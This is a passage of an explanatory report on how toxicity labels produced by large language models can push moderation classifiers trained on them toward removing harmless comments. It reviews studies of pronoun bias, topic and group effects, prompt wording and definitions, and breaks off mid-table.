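# Overmoderation risk when moderation classifiers are trained on toxicity labels from language models

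## How language models came to label training data for moderation

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and acting on them. Large platforms use classifiers to do much of the finding. These are programs that score text on, for example, how likely it is to be toxic. Classifiers learn from labeled examples, and for years most of the labels came from people. Since about 2023, platforms and researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce the labels. They have an LLM label many thousands of comments as toxic or not, then train a smaller, cheaper model, the student classifier, on those labels.

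The danger is overmoderation, which means removing or restricting content that the platform's rules allow. If the LLM labels too many harmless comments toxic, the student model trained on those labels can learn the error, and it then scores everything users post.

People also say "overmoderation" when they think a rule is too strict, which is a different complaint. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". In an online game it may count as toxic because it insults another player, but under a hate-speech rule it may not, because it targets no protected group. If a game forbids insults and its software removes the message, the software has applied the rule correctly, and a player who objects is objecting to the rule. The removal is overmoderation only if the game forbids just hate speech, because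 then the software has made a mistake.

### One comment from prompt to removal

Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, labels this reply under a news article toxic: "I recommend you also read this awesome article". Yue gave Haiku the question that crowd raters had answered about such comments, with the same definitions and four options (very toxic, toxic, hard to say, not toxic). When "you" is changed to "they", Haiku labels the reply not toxic.

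A platform would normally include its own policy in the prompt. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from Meta, the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The example prompt also includes account details such as the name and follower count. The model returns a label, a probability that the content breaks the policy, and its written reasoning.

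Suppose a platform uses Haiku's verdict on the article recommendation to train a moderation filter. (Yue did not do this; the example is a sketch of how such systems work.) The comment enters a training set with the label "toxic", along with perhaps a few hundred thousand other labeled comments. Training adjusts the weights of the filter, called the student, until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest version, the student receives only the text and the label, not the definition in the prompt or the LLM's reasoning.

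Suppose that months later someone writes "you should read the follow-up too", and the student classifier scores the comment 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the platform's threshold is 0.7, the software then hides the comment, sends it to a human reviewer or shows the author a warning. If it hides the comment, a harmless recommendation disappears without anyone having compared it with the rule. The LLM must have repeatedly made the same mistake on similar comments for this to happen, because one wrong label probably wouldn't be enough.

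### Counting the errors

Yue compared Haiku's labels with human ones on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news sites. A comment counts as toxic there if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. Scaled down to 1,000 comments, the result looks like this:

| | Haiku flags it | Haiku does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to the raters | 49 | 27 | 76 |
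| Harmless according to the raters | 174 | 750 | 924 |
| Total | 223 | 777 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all comments that are toxic, is 7.6%. Recall, the share of toxic comments that Haiku flags, is about 65% (49 of 76). The false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that it flags, is 18.8% (174 of 924). Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is only 22% (49 of 223). Haiku flags almost three times as many comments as the raters call toxic.

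"Really are toxic" depends on the human reference label, which is less reliable than it looks in the table. Two thirds of the comments had just four raters, and the raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. Another four raters would have moved some of the 174 into the row above, but probably not most of them.

A false-positive rate means little without the base rate. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, and reports that only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts involved self-harm. At that rate, a classifier that caught every self-harm prompt and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would find all 400 real cases in a million prompts but raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision would be below 4%.

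*Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024), from the games platform Roblox, reports excellent test results for a voice-chat classifier on a dataset rich in violations, of the sort found in abuse reports. It also cautions that false positives become more likely when the classifier is applied to all voice chat, where violations are much rarer.

### Why platforms train a student at all

A platform could in principle have the LLM judge every post instead of training a student classifier on its labels, but the volume of posts is an obstacle. Roblox (2025) reports an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or roughly 70,000 a second. Its text filters handle more than 750,000 requests a second and have to block a bad message within milliseconds.

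An LLM produces its output one piece at a time, each depending on those before it, which makes it slower than a small classifier. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by researchers at Google, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) conclude that checking every post with a large reasoning model is often too slow and too expensive for a big platform. They describe LLMs in live detection mostly as tools for the doubtful cases that smaller models handle badly.

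Google's advertising business met the problem early. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, called the cost and delay of LLMs "prohibitive" for casual use on large collections. Their way round it was to group similar ads, have the LLM review one ad from each group and copy its decision to the others. As *Scaling Up LLM Reviews* reports, this cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold. (It also means that one wrong decision spreads to a whole group of ads, so the multiplication of errors does not strictly require a student.)

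Labelling a training set is much easier for an LLM than moderating live content, because the labels aren't needed immediately. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) explains that models screening videos live must keep up with a strict rate of queries and are typically only a few hundred megabytes. The labelling model runs offline, so it can be far larger.

The size gap between labelling models and the classifiers trained on their labels is narrowing. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) released a labelling model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that applies any written policy it is given and runs on a single consumer graphics card. They report accuracy equal to or better than that of frontier models a hundred times its size. A small forum could run such a model on every post instead of training a smaller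 classifier. The model still looks large for Roblox's volumes, since the most compact voice classifier that Roblox described in 2024 had 48 million parameters, nearly two hundred times fewer.

The other half of the explanation is that human labels are slow and expensive to produce. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Meta's researchers wrote that expert reviewers need about two months of training and then produce several hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred seed labels to several thousand good ones takes months and raises the cost of labelling about tenfold. The labels are also noisy. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on offensive advertisements at Google, found that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they review is inoffensive.

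Labelling abusive material also harms the people who do it. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) lists relief from this psychological strain as a benefit of machine labelling, along with more consistent labels and a policy cycle cut from months to hours.

### Who does it, and how much they disclose

OpenAI's earlier classifier, described by Markov and colleagues, still relied mainly on human labels. The team used GPT-3 to write extra examples for rare categories such as self-harm, and people inspected many of them. The classifier got worse when the team added many unchecked synthetic examples whose labels came from the instructions in the prompt.

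A year later OpenAI proposed a bigger role for the language model. Policy experts label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 receives the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels, and the experts study the disagreements and clarify the policy until the results satisfy them. For large volumes, OpenAI wrote, "we can use GPT‑4's predictions to fine-tune a much smaller model", which would make the smaller model a student classifier. OpenAI warned that GPT-4's judgements could carry biases from its training and asked for humans to stay involved. Semafor, covering the announcement, reported that the method did better than lightly trained moderators and worse than experienced ones. OpenAI knew of customers already moderating with GPT-4, but none had agreed to be named.

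Roblox trained its voice classifier on machine-generated labels that did not come from an LLM. The company had almost no labelled speech, so it converted recordings to text, ran its existing text filter over the transcripts and trained the voice model on the resulting labels, which took "weeks instead of years". For the final test, Roblox used labels from its human moderators because it did not trust machine labels there. If the filter had also labelled the test data, the voice model would have been scored as correct for flagging any harmless phrase that the filter habitually flagged, and the test would have missed that overmoderation.

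By 2025, LLMs were also part of the process. Roblox writes that both AI and human experts generate and label its training examples, and that LLMs can produce millions of artificial examples with labels, even for rare violations. The company says it trains its systems to miss fewer violations, "erring on the side of removing anything that could include a policy violation", while also working to reduce false positives. When a user wins an appeal, the example goes back into the dataset. Roblox does not say what share of its labels come from machines, or how often those labels are wrong.

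Google's advertising paper gives more detail and is the clearest case of a student model in live use. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's LLM, on human-labelled pairs of search queries and ads. This teacher then labelled billions more pairs, and the student learned from the teacher's labels alone. The student is part of a system that processes around 100 billion pairs a day on roughly a hundred ordinary processors and ten specialised chips. It blocks about one offer in 10,000. If both figures count the same thing, it blocks about ten million ads a day based on machine labels.

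In a live comparison, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs served by more than 80% relative to the older classifier, with no rise in the false-positive rate. Another Gemini model judged the results. Kumar and colleagues chose a different architecture for the judge so that it and the teacher would make fewer of the same mistakes. They also tested the student on human labels, where it did far better than its predecessor. This is good evidence that the arrangement works at scale, but weaker evidence about comments, because blocking an ad doesn't stop anyone from taking part in a conversation, and because the teacher learned from human labels, while a prompted LLM is given only a definition. The short-video labeller also needs human-labelled examples first.

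Platforms can also use LLM labels to measure violations rather than to train a classifier. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest has an LLM label a daily sample of what users saw to estimate how much of it broke the rules. A labeling error there distorts the estimate but does not by itself remove any content.

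Language models are thus already used to label training data for moderation. Kath and colleagues treat label generation as the first of four stages at which LLMs enter moderation, and already list over-prediction of abuse among its hazards. It is harder to say how many of the filters that screen ordinary comments were trained on LLM labels, because companies publish their methods much more readily than the makeup and error rates of their training sets.

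### The closure of Perspective

The field relied on a machine labeller long before it had LLMs. Perspective, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it launched in 2017, came to cover 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Its definition of toxicity, a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment likely to make people leave a discussion, became almost a standard.

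Researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels for other classifiers, often by applying an arbitrary threshold such as 0.7, and then evaluated those classifiers with Perspective again. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this hides errors, because a classifier that has copied Perspective's mistakes scores well on a test that contains them. Perspective's scoring also changed over time, as Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%.

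The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February and offers no direct help with migration.

Existing Perspective users seem likely to move to LLMs, though this is partly a guess. Yue expects LLMs to make the next measurements of toxicity. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the support site of the forum software Discourse, one participant recommends the software's own LLM-based moderation feature to a Perspective user, and another asks about switching to general LLMs after learning of Perspective's closure.

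Perspective had faults, but it gave everyone the same published definition of toxicity. With an LLM, whoever writes the prompt supplies the definition, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. By 2024, researchers had warned that overmoderation could get worse if labels changed with the prompt's wording.

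## Which harmless comments language models label as toxic

How much harmless speech gets labeled toxic depends first of all on which language model does the labeling. Haiku flagged 22% of the news comments. When Yue gave other models the same question, Sonnet 5.5, also from Anthropic, flagged 27% on a 5% sample of the articles, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, flagged 57%. All three models received the same question and definitions as the raters, so the wording of the prompt can't explain the spread. A classifier trained on Qwen's labels would learn from a dataset in which most news comments are labeled toxic.

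Of the comments that the raters found harmless, the commenting platform had rejected 4.4%, while Haiku flagged 18.8%.

### Comments that say "you"

Haiku is far more likely to flag a harmless comment that addresses someone. Yue counted the second-person words in each comment (such as "you", "your" and "yourself", including the "you" that means people in general) and calculated the false-positive rate at each count. The table below includes Detoxify, an older open-source toxicity classifier, which Yue set to flag only as many comments as the raters did. The last row scores one randomly chosen rater against the majority of the others.

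| Share of harmless comments flagged | No second-person word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| One crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Comment length doesn't explain why comments with more "you"s were labeled toxic more often. Longer comments contain more "you"s and have more room to offend, but the increase appeared within each of five bands of comment length.

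A count like this can't separate the effect of the pronoun from the effect of whatever tends to come with it, since someone who writes "you" four times is often arguing with somebody. Yue therefore used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their" and so on in all 24,116 comments in the sample that contained second-person words. Haiku labelled the originals and the edits together in shuffled order. Among harmless comments with one second-person word, the edit lowered Haiku's flag rate by 4.8 percentage points. The drop was 13 points for those with three such words and 12 points for those with four or more.

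The reverse edit, turning "they" into "you" in clearly harmless comments, raised Haiku's flag rate by about five percentage points, for example from 17.0% to 22.1% among comments that open a thread. Mechanical swaps can produce odd sentences, so Yue also had Sonnet paraphrase comments while keeping their meaning, tone and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrases that kept "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person.

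Second-person pronouns therefore cause some false positives by themselves, but fewer than the table might suggest. Harmless comments with four or more second-person words have a false-positive rate 39 points above those with none, and removing the pronouns closes only about 12 points of that gap. Across all the harmless comments in the sample, removing the pronouns cut Haiku's false-positive rate from 18.8% to 15.8%. The remaining false positives presumably come from other things people do when they address each other, such as disagreeing or asking pointed questions.

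Yue's headline figure, that rewriting removes two thirds of the distortion, refers to how toxicity appears to change as a conversation goes on. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity falls very slightly with each level of reply in the raters' labels, but rises by almost a percentage point per level in Haiku's, and "you" accounts for most of that false rise. In moderation, these mistakes would affect people who talk to each other more than people who only comment on an article.

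A model could plausibly learn to associate "you" with toxicity because insults usually have a target, and the pronoun often marks it. The same rewriting lowered the share of toxic comments that Haiku caught from 65.0% to 60.7%, so a labeller that ignored the pronoun entirely would miss some real abuse.

In Yue's test, also giving the model the parent comment (the one being answered) increased the false rise in toxicity among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though this context could have helped the model treat "you" as an ordinary part of replying. Where both the reply and its parent contained "you", Haiku flagged 36% of the harmless replies at the first level and 50% of those at the fifth level or deeper. Rewriting the pronouns in both comments lowered these rates only to 30% and 41%, which suggests that Haiku responds to the appearance of an argument as well as to the word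 "you".

Human raters, by contrast, called fewer replies toxic when they saw the parent comment. In an earlier study, raters saw the parent comments for 9,903 of these replies and called 1.2% of the replies toxic. The original raters, who had not seen the parent comments, had called 7.2% toxic.

The bias also appears in models from developers other than Anthropic. Yue compared seven LLMs after adjusting each to flag only as many comments as the raters did, which removes differences in overall strictness. All seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none, and the highest ratio was 5.1. Detoxify, an older classifier, has a similar bias, with a ratio of 3.2, but it does less damage because Detoxify flags so few harmless comments overall.

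Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. When Yue asked it about the problem that each site's raters had looked for (hate speech, abuse or personal attacks), Haiku flagged harmless comments with "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than those without. It did not do this in conversations between people and chatbots, where more than half of the safe messages address the other party anyway.

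### Offensive words and political topics

The common explanation for false alarms is that models react to swear words and slurs. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation using comments that people had labelled harmless in three datasets. GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained an offensive term, and GPT-4o then labelled each one toxic or not toxic.

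Most of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged as toxic in Civil Comments, a dataset of news comments, contained no offensive term. In a sample of 30,000 harmless comments, it flagged 49% of those with an offensive term and less than 6% of the others. But fewer than one in twenty contained such a term, so comments without one made up 70% of the false positives. That share was lower in the other two datasets, which are collections of hateful and offensive posts: 42% in one and 26% in the other. Wang and colleagues put the share at roughly half, which understates it for ordinary news comments. If a platform hosting such comments corrected only the labels of those containing slurs or profanity, most of GPT-4o's false positives would remain.

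GPT-4o flagged about 7.5% of the harmless news comments overall, well below Haiku's 18.8% in Yue's test, but the two prompts differed too much for a direct comparison. GPT-4o's rate fell to 1.7% when it rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only ratings of 4 or 5 counted as toxic.

Wang and colleagues then ran eleven LLMs on the news comments. All of them made more mistakes on comments with offensive terms. Commercial models made fewer mistakes than open ones, and within each group the larger models tended to make fewer than their smaller variants.

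To find out what else leads the models to label harmless comments as toxic, Wang and colleagues took flagged harmless comments that had fewer than ten words and no offensive term, such as "Silence would suit you better". They prompted the model that had flagged each comment to describe who was likely to have written it and in what situation. For this example, GPT-4 Turbo described a heated debate on an online forum. They then used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, to measure how close the comment and the described scene each were to a topic such as politics. If the scene was closer to politics than the comment was, the model had introduced the topic.

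For each topic, the index I is the share of comments where the scene was closer to the topic minus the share where it was further away. Some topics will turn up in any imagined scene, so Wang and colleagues also computed the index for comments that the model had correctly left alone, and took the difference:

ΔI = I(false positives) − I(correctly unflagged comments)

A positive ΔI means the topic comes up more often when the model makes a mistake. Across GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, ΔI was strongly positive for debate, conspiracy and politics, and close to zero for most racial groups. GPT-4 Turbo made the fewest mistakes but showed the strongest contrast on those three topics. A more capable model may therefore produce fewer wrong labels, but with the errors more concentrated in particular topics. That would be a problem for a classifier trained on those labels, because consistent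 mistakes are easier to learn than random ones.

The imagined scenes are weak evidence about why a model flagged a comment. A model can invent a political setting after flagging a comment, and the researchers drew most of their topics from the scenes of false positives. A second experiment avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments and had the models rate the result. The table gives the share that each model then flagged.

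| Introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, about something | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A colleague, about the workplace | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A Democrat, about politics | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican, about politics | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |
| A politician, about politics | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |

Naming a Republican more than doubled GPT-3.5's false-positive rate, and all three models flagged the "Republican" comments more often than the "Democrat" ones. However, no introduction added more than 1.2 points, which is small next to the five points that a changed pronoun added for Haiku. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), LLM labellers also over-flagged TikTok comments about border control, but these made up only about 3% of the disagreements with human labellers.

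### Comments about particular groups

Early evidence of over-labelling came from hate speech, where the mere mention of a group seemed to trigger it. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested three models on a mix of indirectly hateful and harmless posts. LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral-8x7b caught much of the hate but also flagged many harmless posts. On one dataset, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. One harmless post in the data was the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports a crime against a group and contains no hostility towards it.

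The same two models did not label too many comments as toxic on a third dataset, whose harmless examples rarely combined a sensitive group with a sensitive topic. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation, although the datasets also differ in other ways. GPT-3.5 was fairly balanced on all three datasets and, if anything, missed slightly too many toxic comments.

These models are now several generations old, but a newer one, GPT-5-mini, also labels harmless texts as hateful more often than it misses hateful ones. HateBench is a collection of LLM-written texts about 34 identity groups, which people labelled as hateful or not. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label new texts for a repeat of the original study, because there were too many to label by hand. They first checked it against the original human labels and found that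 it called 748 non-hateful texts hateful (about 18% of them, by the original dataset's counts) and 270 hateful texts non-hateful (about 7%). In a further check on 900 new texts, it made 58 errors of the first kind and 19 of the second.

GPT-5-mini's labels were clearly less reliable for some groups than for others. Becker and colleagues report F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. It was 0.96 for texts about Christians and Mormons and 0.92 for men, but 0.75 for Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.77 for non-binary people. A low F1 can come from false alarms or from misses, and it also depends on how many of the texts about a group are hateful, so these scores don't show whether harmless speech about the low-scoring groups is flagged more often. All the texts were machine-written, many by small models that sometimes produce nonsense, and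 GPT-5-mini's labels differed from people's most often on the output of one of those small models.

Slurs are a harder case because members of the targeted group may use the same word with affection or pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight LLM-based systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Four were general models such as GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. At least five members of the targeted community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it to demean. No system's labels reliably matched these judgements, and all eight systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Being built for moderation made little difference. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their decisions.

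The annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often doesn't know. A system can also get this task wrong by mistaking a demeaning post for a friendly one, as well as the reverse. So Chance and Chang show that LLM labels are unreliable on reclaimed slurs, which is a problem for anyone training on those labels, but we can't tell from poor agreement alone how much of the unreliability is over-labelling.

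The best-known evidence on dialect comes from classifiers trained on human labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies in which such classifiers predicted abuse more often in tweets written in African American English, a bias already present in the human labels. An LLM might have absorbed the same bias from its own training, but these studies did not test prompted LLMs.

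### Models that miss toxic comments instead

In some tests, language models miss more rule-breaking comments than they wrongly flag harmless ones. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the written rules of 95 Reddit communities and had it judge 1,000 comments from each, half of which the moderators had removed. In 87% of its disagreements with the moderators, GPT-3.5 failed to flag a comment they had removed. It did especially badly in communities such as r/AskHistorians, where deciding whether an answer breaks the rules takes expert knowledge. One exception was a forum for sexual images, where most of its errors were false alarms, often because it flagged the sexual content that the forum is for.

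Part of the difference arises because moderators remove comments for many reasons besides toxicity, and a model that mainly detects offensive content will miss the rest. The model version also mattered. On the same comments with the same prompts, GPT-3.5's median recall fell from 63% to 40% between its March and June 2023 releases, while its median precision rose from 75% to 83%.

In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments and compared the results with human labels on 500 of them. People marked 46 of the 500 as hateful, while Claude flagged 26, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. On average, the models missed 80% of the hateful comments. A classifier trained on such labels would flag very few harmless comments, but it would also miss most of the hateful ones.

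Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, which told the models to answer "No" when unsure. This probably contributed, but the human annotators had the same instructions and still found several times as much hate. The models must also have failed to recognise much of it, or been unsure far more often than people were. The 80% is a rough figure because it is based on only 46 hateful comments.

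Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 LLMs on 5,000 Bengali (Bangla) comments and found more instability in the labels than bias in one direction. Labels shifted with small changes to the prompt, and could shift when the prompt told the model to answer as a woman or as a man. Larger models were not reliably better, unlike in Wang and colleagues' English tests.

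Even in English, strictness about hate speech seems to be falling as models improve. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a survey of ten questions that runs from mild disrespect to calls for genocide, which thousands of people had already answered about social media comments. Their statistical model separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a particular rater says so:

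log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side of the equation compares the chance that a rater picks answer k with the chance that they pick the next milder answer. On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer k, and α is the rater's own threshold. A rater with a higher α needs a more hateful comment before giving the same answer. Across 33 LLMs, α tended to be higher in more capable models (its correlation with a general measure of capability was 0.52).

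A hate-speech scale built from the answers of nine of these models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ranked comments in almost the same order as one built from human answers (rank correlation 0.92). If LLMs and people mostly agree on which comments are worse, much of the over-labelling comes from a toxicity threshold that is too low, and raising it would fix that part. A higher threshold wouldn't fix the bias against "you", which remained in Yue's test even when every model was made to flag as many comments as the raters did.

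Sachdeva and Boudol's result also doesn't fully apply to toxicity, which is a much broader category than hate. On news comments, Sonnet, the larger model, flagged more than Haiku.

### When the raters may be wrong

Some of what these studies count as over-labelling is rudeness that the human raters let pass. Haiku labelled "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as toxic, which counts as a false positive because no rater did. Haiku dropped the label when Yue's rewriting changed "you" to "they". Under a definition of toxicity that includes rude and disrespectful comments, Haiku's original label looks better. The same goes for "Silence would suit you better" in the data of Wang and colleagues.

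There are other reasons not to treat the crowd's labels as the truth. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) cites research in which LLM labels were sometimes better than the crowd labels used as the reference. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reviews a study in which raters with more racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English, so an LLM that disagreed with those raters might well be right.

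Many disagreements between models and human raters also concern comments that divide the raters themselves. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared about 75,000 labels from three LLMs on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness with the answers of individual raters. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater was how evenly the human raters had split. This is partly arithmetic, since no label can match more than half of the raters when they split equally. The raters' gender, race and education mattered much less. At most, a model was about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another, and the group it agreed with more often varied by dataset.

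If most of Haiku's extra flags came from raters missing insults or from honest disagreement, the flags should cluster on comments that at least one rater found objectionable. Yue found that 73% of the harmless comments had not received a single vote for toxicity or for a subtype such as insult. Among these, Haiku flagged 8.3% of the comments with no second-person words and 42.9% of those with four or more. The lead paint comment shows that even a unanimous panel can miss an insult, but raters would have to miss insults very often, and mostly in comments with second-person words, to explain a gap that large.

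Yue also simulated a labeller whose flags depended only on how toxic the raters would find each comment. Its false positives rose with reply depth at most a quarter as steeply as Haiku's, which suggests that Haiku was not simply stricter than the raters.

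## How the prompt changes the share of comments labelled toxic

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) warn in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* that prompts could make overmoderation worse. They had three LLMs label 3,480 social media comments, of which crowd workers had marked 595 (17.1%) as toxic. Each model labelled every comment under 16 prompts, which covered every combination of four choices: whether to define toxicity, whether to request an explanation, whether to ask for a yes or no or for a number between 0 and 1, and whether to use the full prompt or a version about half as long.

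Falcon-7b, a small open model, labelled 78.4% of the comments toxic when the prompt asked only for an answer and 91.6% when it also asked for an explanation. Atreja and colleagues warned that a moderation model trained on such labels could remove more content, adding to concerns about overmoderation that Emilio Ferrara raised in 2023. They did not train such a model, and Falcon-7b is a weak example of the problem.

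### Falcon's error rates

Atreja and colleagues report Falcon's accuracy (the share of its labels that match the crowd's) but not its false-positive rate. The false-positive rate follows from the accuracy and the share labelled toxic. If p is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then:

accuracy = pr + (1 − p)(1 − f)

share labelled toxic = pr + (1 − p)f

Adding the two lines cancels f and leaves 2pr + (1 − p). For the prompts with explanations, accuracy was 0.232 and the share labelled toxic was 0.916, for a sum of 1.148. Since 1 − p is 0.829, pr must be 0.160. Dividing that by the base rate of 0.171 gives a recall of about 93%, and the second line then gives a false-positive rate of about 91%. The same steps work for the prompts without explanations.

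| Falcon-7b, average of eight prompts | Accuracy | Share labelled toxic | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 32.3% | 78.4% | 81% | 78% |
| Explanation | 23.2% | 91.6% | 93% | 91% |

Falcon flagged harmless comments almost as often as toxic ones under both kinds of prompt, with or without explanations. A comment it flagged had a 17% to 18% chance of being toxic, compared with 17.1% for a comment picked at random, so its labels carried almost no information.

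The accuracy figures leave out about one in eight of Falcon's answers because they were unusable, and the calculation assumes that this doesn't change the base rate of toxic comments. If Falcon failed more often on toxic comments than on harmless ones, or the reverse, the true rates would differ a little. But even if the base rate among the usable answers were two percentage points higher or lower, Falcon would still have flagged more than 90% of the harmless comments when the prompt required an explanation.

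Falcon did worst when the prompt asked for a yes or no. Its accuracy was 17.7%, about what it would score by labelling every comment toxic. Explanations could therefore do little to raise the share labelled toxic on those prompts, so most of the 13-point increase probably came from the prompts that asked for a number.

Whichever prompt produced them, these labels were so poor that anyone who read fifty would have rejected them. Still, the example shows that a small change to a prompt can move the share of comments labelled toxic by 13 percentage points. A labeller that is good enough to trust is a bigger danger for moderation, because its extra false positives could go unnoticed.

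The other two models did better. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) averaged 71% accuracy and Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82%, although labelling every comment harmless would have scored 82.9%. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by five points and PaLM 2's by six. The shortened prompts lowered their accuracy by four and seven points, respectively. Including a definition of toxicity raised ChatGPT's accuracy by almost four points and slightly lowered PaLM 2's. Asking ChatGPT for an explanation made no difference to its accuracy.

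Accuracy can set a minimum on how many harmless comments a model flagged, though it doesn't show whether a prompt made the model flag too much or too little overall. Only 17.1% of the comments were toxic, so missed toxic comments can account for at most 17.1 points of error. ChatGPT was wrong about 29% of the time, so it must have flagged at least about 12 harmless comments in every 100 comments, which means a false-positive rate of at least 14% among harmless comments.

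All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and much better ones have long since replaced them, so the later experiments matter more for anyone labelling comments today.

### Definitions and examples

The obvious remedy for an LLM that labels too many comments toxic is to define "toxic" more precisely in the prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this with nine LLMs on six toxicity datasets, five of which supply the main results. The models first labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset using a prompt that only named the category, such as "toxic" or "hateful". They then labelled the same texts using prompts that included the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both.

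Prompts with the right definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all the longer prompts, the models corrected only 34.8% of their original errors. This figure somewhat understates the effect of prompting because it includes prompts that deliberately gave the wrong definition, but the small gain from the right definition also suggests that the effect is limited. The figure combines missed toxic comments with false positives, so we can't use it to work out how many harmless comments a better prompt would have cleared.

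The errors that models made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. A longer prompt corrected about half of the wrong answers when the model had rated its confidence at 60% to 70%, but only 21% when it had rated it above 90%. Casanova and colleagues also tried a three-step conversation, in which the model saw some examples, then the definition, and then a request to reconsider, along with its own earlier answers. This corrected 18.7% of the errors overall, and only 8.5% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

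Casanova and colleagues suspect that a model's own concept of toxicity affects how it labels comments. They prompted each model to describe the concept in its own words, then used embedding models to score how close the description was to the dataset's definition. Models whose descriptions were closer tended to label that dataset more accurately (the correlation was 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset, after adjusting for dataset difficulty). This doesn't prove that the model's concept causes the errors, because better models might be better at both describing toxicity and labelling it.

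### The wrong definition

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from other datasets. Whether the models then flagged more or fewer comments depended on how broad each definition was. The table's third column is the share of texts that the models flagged minus the share that people had flagged.

| Definition in the prompt | What it covers | Difference from human share (points) | Average stated confidence |
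|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Twitter) | Hatred or insults aimed at identity groups | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News) | Threats or demeaning language based on identity | −7.2 | 90.6% |
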